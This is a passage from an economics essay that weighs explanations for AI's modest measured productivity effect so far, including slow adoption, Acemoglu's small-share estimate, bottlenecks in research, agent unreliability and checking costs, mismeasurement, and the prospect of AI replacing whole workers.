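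Electricity is also just one precedent, and it required new buildings, whereas an AI agent arrives over a firm's existing internet connection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now deliver new capabilities instantly, but think this removes only one of several delays and probably speeds up diffusion only slightly. The dip in the J-curve can't by itself be evidence of a coming rise, because a firm that is wasting its money on AI shows the same dip as one that is investing wisely. Someone who uses the J-curve to explain flat productivity should be able to point to firms' spending on retraining and redesign.

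### A small share of tasks, times a modest saving

Even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow, it might not save very much. If the cost of tasks that make up 5% of the economy falls by 20%, the economy as a whole gets about 1% more from the same resources. This rule, a version of what economists call Hulten's theorem, is the basis of the best-known low estimate, by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. The paper first circulated in 2024, with these numbers:

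| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect, weighted by pay | 19.9% | Ratings of individual tasks |
| Part of it worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Work affected | 4.6% | 19.9% × 23% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Average of two experiments, on writing (40%) and customer support (14%) |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | National data |
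| Saving in total costs | 15.4% | 27% × 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.71% | 4.6% × 15.4% |

The gain of 0.71% is for a whole decade. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blogger at the economics blog Marginal Revolution warned readers not to mistake it for an annual figure, but thought 0.71 points a year would have been plausible. Acemoglu later lowered the figure to 0.66%. He also argued that the experiments had used easy-to-learn tasks with clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks reduced the original 0.71% to less than 0.55%.

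The arithmetic is right, but several of the inputs have aged badly. The figure of 23% comes from systems that interpret images, which a firm often has to build specially for one purpose, while a general chatbot needs much less of that. The two experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. And people were already using AI to help with about 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected it to affect over ten years. (The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since his is weighted by pay and counts only tasks on which AI cuts costs.)

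Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines 207,000 research sessions with a survey and an economic model to give a newer estimate of how much research work AI could take over. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), it found that current AI, fully used, could take over 27% to 52% of the hours a new study requires, with a median of 38%. Researchers' work suits AI better than most people's does, so these shares are too high for the whole economy. The table below keeps Acemoglu's formula and his 57% for labour's share of costs, and changes the other inputs. The last three rows are illustrations, not forecasts.

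| Work AI could affect | Part worth automating | Saving in labour costs | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 19% | 1.8% |

Published estimates vary about as widely. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's framework and got between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated from conversations with Claude that the models of the time could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth if they spread through the economy within a decade. That estimate left out much of the time people spend checking the results. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, start from actual use. About 40% of American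 adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saves a quarter of that time, labour productivity rises by between 0.125% and 0.875%. A formula that gives such different answers is much more useful for showing which assumption matters than for predicting growth.

Acemoglu's method also leaves things out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside its most important channels, especially faster research. The post argues that even a fairly mild change, such as more fields making advances by using a lot of computing power, could double productivity growth. This is a good objection over the long run. Acemoglu's method measures the gains from doing today's tasks more cheaply, so it would have counted electricity mainly as a cheaper substitute for steam. The objection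 is weaker over ten years, because a discovery made in year six still has to become a product that people buy.

### The steps that AI doesn't speed up

Suppose AI does 60% of a job ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest. A job that took 100 hours now takes 40 hours for the unchanged part and 6 for the part AI does, so output rises about 2.2 times. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k:

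increase in output = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If AI does 60% of a job ten times faster, it multiplies output by 2.2, and even infinitely fast AI would multiply it by only 2.5. Extending AI to more of the job has a much larger effect. The same tenfold speed-up multiplies output by 5.3 when it covers 90% of the work and by 9.2 when it covers 99%. If bottlenecks are the main constraint, economic effects could stay modest for years and then rise steeply as the last slow steps disappear.

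Researchers have studied this most closely in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and that they spent most of that time on more research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as running experiments and collecting data. About 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and about 25% had a shorter one.

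Checking AI's output also takes time. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five hours. The backlog is also ambiguous, because a longer list of ideas may just contain more bad ones. Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the study didn't look at the ideas' quality. The scientists also came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI.

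*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) gives firmer evidence about output, from a randomised trial. Anthropic recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, free use of Claude Code for two months. Six months into the trial, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had finished no more papers. A bottleneck could explain this, but so could the short length of the trial, since a social science paper often takes more than six months. The groups also didn't differ much in their use of AI, with 42% of those given free access using it for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial could therefore have detected only a very large effect on the number of finished papers.

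One objection is that people work hardest on whatever is holding them up. A laboratory with too many hypotheses can buy robots, or use AI to choose which experiments to run. In mathematics and much of computer science, a computer can also do the testing. In scenarios from Anthropic's economic model, which are not forecasts, research output in statistics and computer science is about twice the old level with current AI, and up to 16 times that level if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. By the arithmetic above, a 16-fold rise means that the work takes only about 6% of the time it used to, which leaves very little time for steps such as committee meetings.

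Checking may be harder to reduce than laboratory work. More capable models can help, but *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that they can also produce more interconnected material to check and lead researchers into fields they don't know well enough to judge. The Stanford biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are still limited mostly to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

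### Systems that nobody can leave alone

AI may not do its own part of the work well, though people who blame bottlenecks for slow economic effects usually assume it does. Agents still fail many realistic jobs, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised everything the agents produced in its October test.

Unreliability can cancel out the value of a large improvement in capability. Suppose a task takes a person an hour. An agent attempts it in the background, the person spends 15 minutes checking the result, and if it is wrong, the person does the whole task. If the agent succeeds half the time, the average is 45 minutes, a saving of a quarter. But if checking takes 40 minutes, because the result is a legal argument instead of a spreadsheet, the same agent raises the average to 70 minutes. It would have to succeed two-thirds of the time to break even. An improvement from 30% to 60% would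 be a large gain on a benchmark, but a sensible firm still wouldn't use the agent for this task because it would lose time.

Much of the remaining value comes when people can stop checking. With the 15-minute check, raising the success rate from 80% to 99% cuts the average time from 27 minutes to just under 16, and nearly all of the remaining time is the check. Scientists are still some way from dropping it. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of more than half a million messages, found that scientists ask for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request requires greater expertise.

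This explanation fits programming well, because tests make the work easy to check and agents have found many paying customers. It is less convincing for firms that don't use AI at all. A firm that has never tried an agent can't have learned from experience that agents make mistakes, though its managers may have read about them. Human employees make mistakes too, and firms have long managed them with reviews, approvals and insurance. If firms can adapt these to AI, an unreliable agent may be quite useful, but then the obstacle is partly organisational again.

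### Gains that the statistics miss

Productivity statistics can miss some of the gains from AI. Suppose an employee uses AI to finish 40 hours' work in 38 and takes the other two hours off without telling the employer. The employer still records 40 hours and the same output, so measured productivity doesn't change, although output per hour actually worked has risen by about 5%. The employee has good reason not to mention the saved time, because the employer would probably fill it with more work. Statistics can also miss improvements in quality, such as clearer hospital letters, and the value of free services.

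Some employees probably use AI without their employers' knowledge, but that doesn't prove that it saves them time. The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey mostly put the hours they saved back into research, which suggests that they, at least, aren't all using the time for leisure.

Mismeasurement could matter to statisticians, but it is too small to hide the automation of much economic work. Stanford estimates AI's value to consumers at $172 billion, about half a per cent of American GDP. Even if official figures had missed all of it, adding it back over three years would raise annual growth by less than 0.2 percentage points.

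### Whether inertia can be tested

Sam Altman blamed the economy's inertia when he conceded that AI companies had been too ambitious on timelines. Inertia may well be part of the reason, but it doesn't excuse the forecasts. Paul David's history of the electric motor had been available for decades when Altman predicted that agents would materially change companies' output in 2025. Anyone who promises an economic effect by a certain date is also forecasting how quickly customers will change, and is responsible for that forecast too.

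The claim that the economy has inertia can't be tested without a date or a size, because small effects would confirm it and large ones would only show that the inertia had ended. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes come close to making such a claim. They write in their guide that many readers see the thesis as "almost tautological". They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, declined to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045, and said that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views.

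They have made some predictions that could prove wrong, though. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither prediction is about how fast the economy changes. They also said they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. This caveat first appeared in a footnote to a guide whose main text said their reasoning would survive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one through self-improvement. That is more careful, but it exempts the case that people argue about most, and METR's findings at Anthropic have since made that case harder to set aside. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani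 and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation to study the prospects of self-improvement and the bottlenecks between capability and its effects.

A better test is to ask what each explanation predicts that the others don't.

| Main obstacle | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption | New and reorganised firms pull far ahead of rivals using the same models, and gains keep growing even if models stop improving |
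| Small shares | Gains rise in proportion to the working hours for which people use AI, without a surge |
| Bottlenecks | Fully digital work speeds up a lot, while queues grow at laboratories, courts and other slow steps |
| Unreliability | Gains jump soon after more dependable models appear, in old and new firms alike |
| Mismeasurement | Employees privately report shorter working days, and output rises where employers can count it |

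The results from Mollick's small teams are consistent with slow adoption, and the contrast between mathematics and biology is consistent with bottlenecks, but neither is a clean test. The teams may have chosen the projects that AI does best, in which case a shortage of suitable tasks would explain their colleagues' results just as well. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving similar firms the same agents and helping half of the firms redesign their work. A year later, they would replace the model in some firms from each group. If the redesign accounted for most of the improvement, Altman's explanation would gain a lot of support. If the new model did, that would mean the earlier agents weren't good enough, which would weaken his explanation.

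### If AI could replace a whole worker

All the historical comparisons involve technologies that did part of a job. Factories had to change their layout because a motor couldn't adapt to the existing one. An AI system that could do everything an office worker does might need no redesign. It could read the same emails, attend the same meetings and ask a colleague when it was unsure, and firms already know how to add a new employee. It could also plan the reorganisation that firms find difficult. If established firms resisted, new ones could adopt the system and undercut them.

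theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will cover the full range of human ability. If it will, theahura writes, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left for people. Narayanan and Kapoor used the same two words for the opposite view, and both claims can seem obvious because they are about different machines. People have to arrange their work around a system that does part of a job. They may not have to do so for a system that can take over the whole of it.

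Even so, theahura's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Even if a machine could do every job, there might not be enough chips for it to do them all at once. For a time, its owners would then use it for the most profitable work, and people would do the rest. Physical work also needs robots, which factories have to build, and laws may require a human doctor or judge. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the consequences of not modernising it have become clear. These constraints wouldn't stop companies from replacing some workers, such as copywriters.

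No such system has existed yet, so the economy's slow response since 2022 is weak evidence about how fast one would spread. Freelance work done entirely at a computer will probably provide an early test, since a client can switch to AI without reorganising a department or dismissing anyone. If agents could do nearly all such projects to a client's standard and clients still hired people at the old rate for years, inertia would be stronger than theahura's argument allows. If most human freelancers lost their clients within months, the slow spread of electric motors would be a poor guide to what came next. By July 2026 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had completed only 16% of projects, so the test hasn't really begun.
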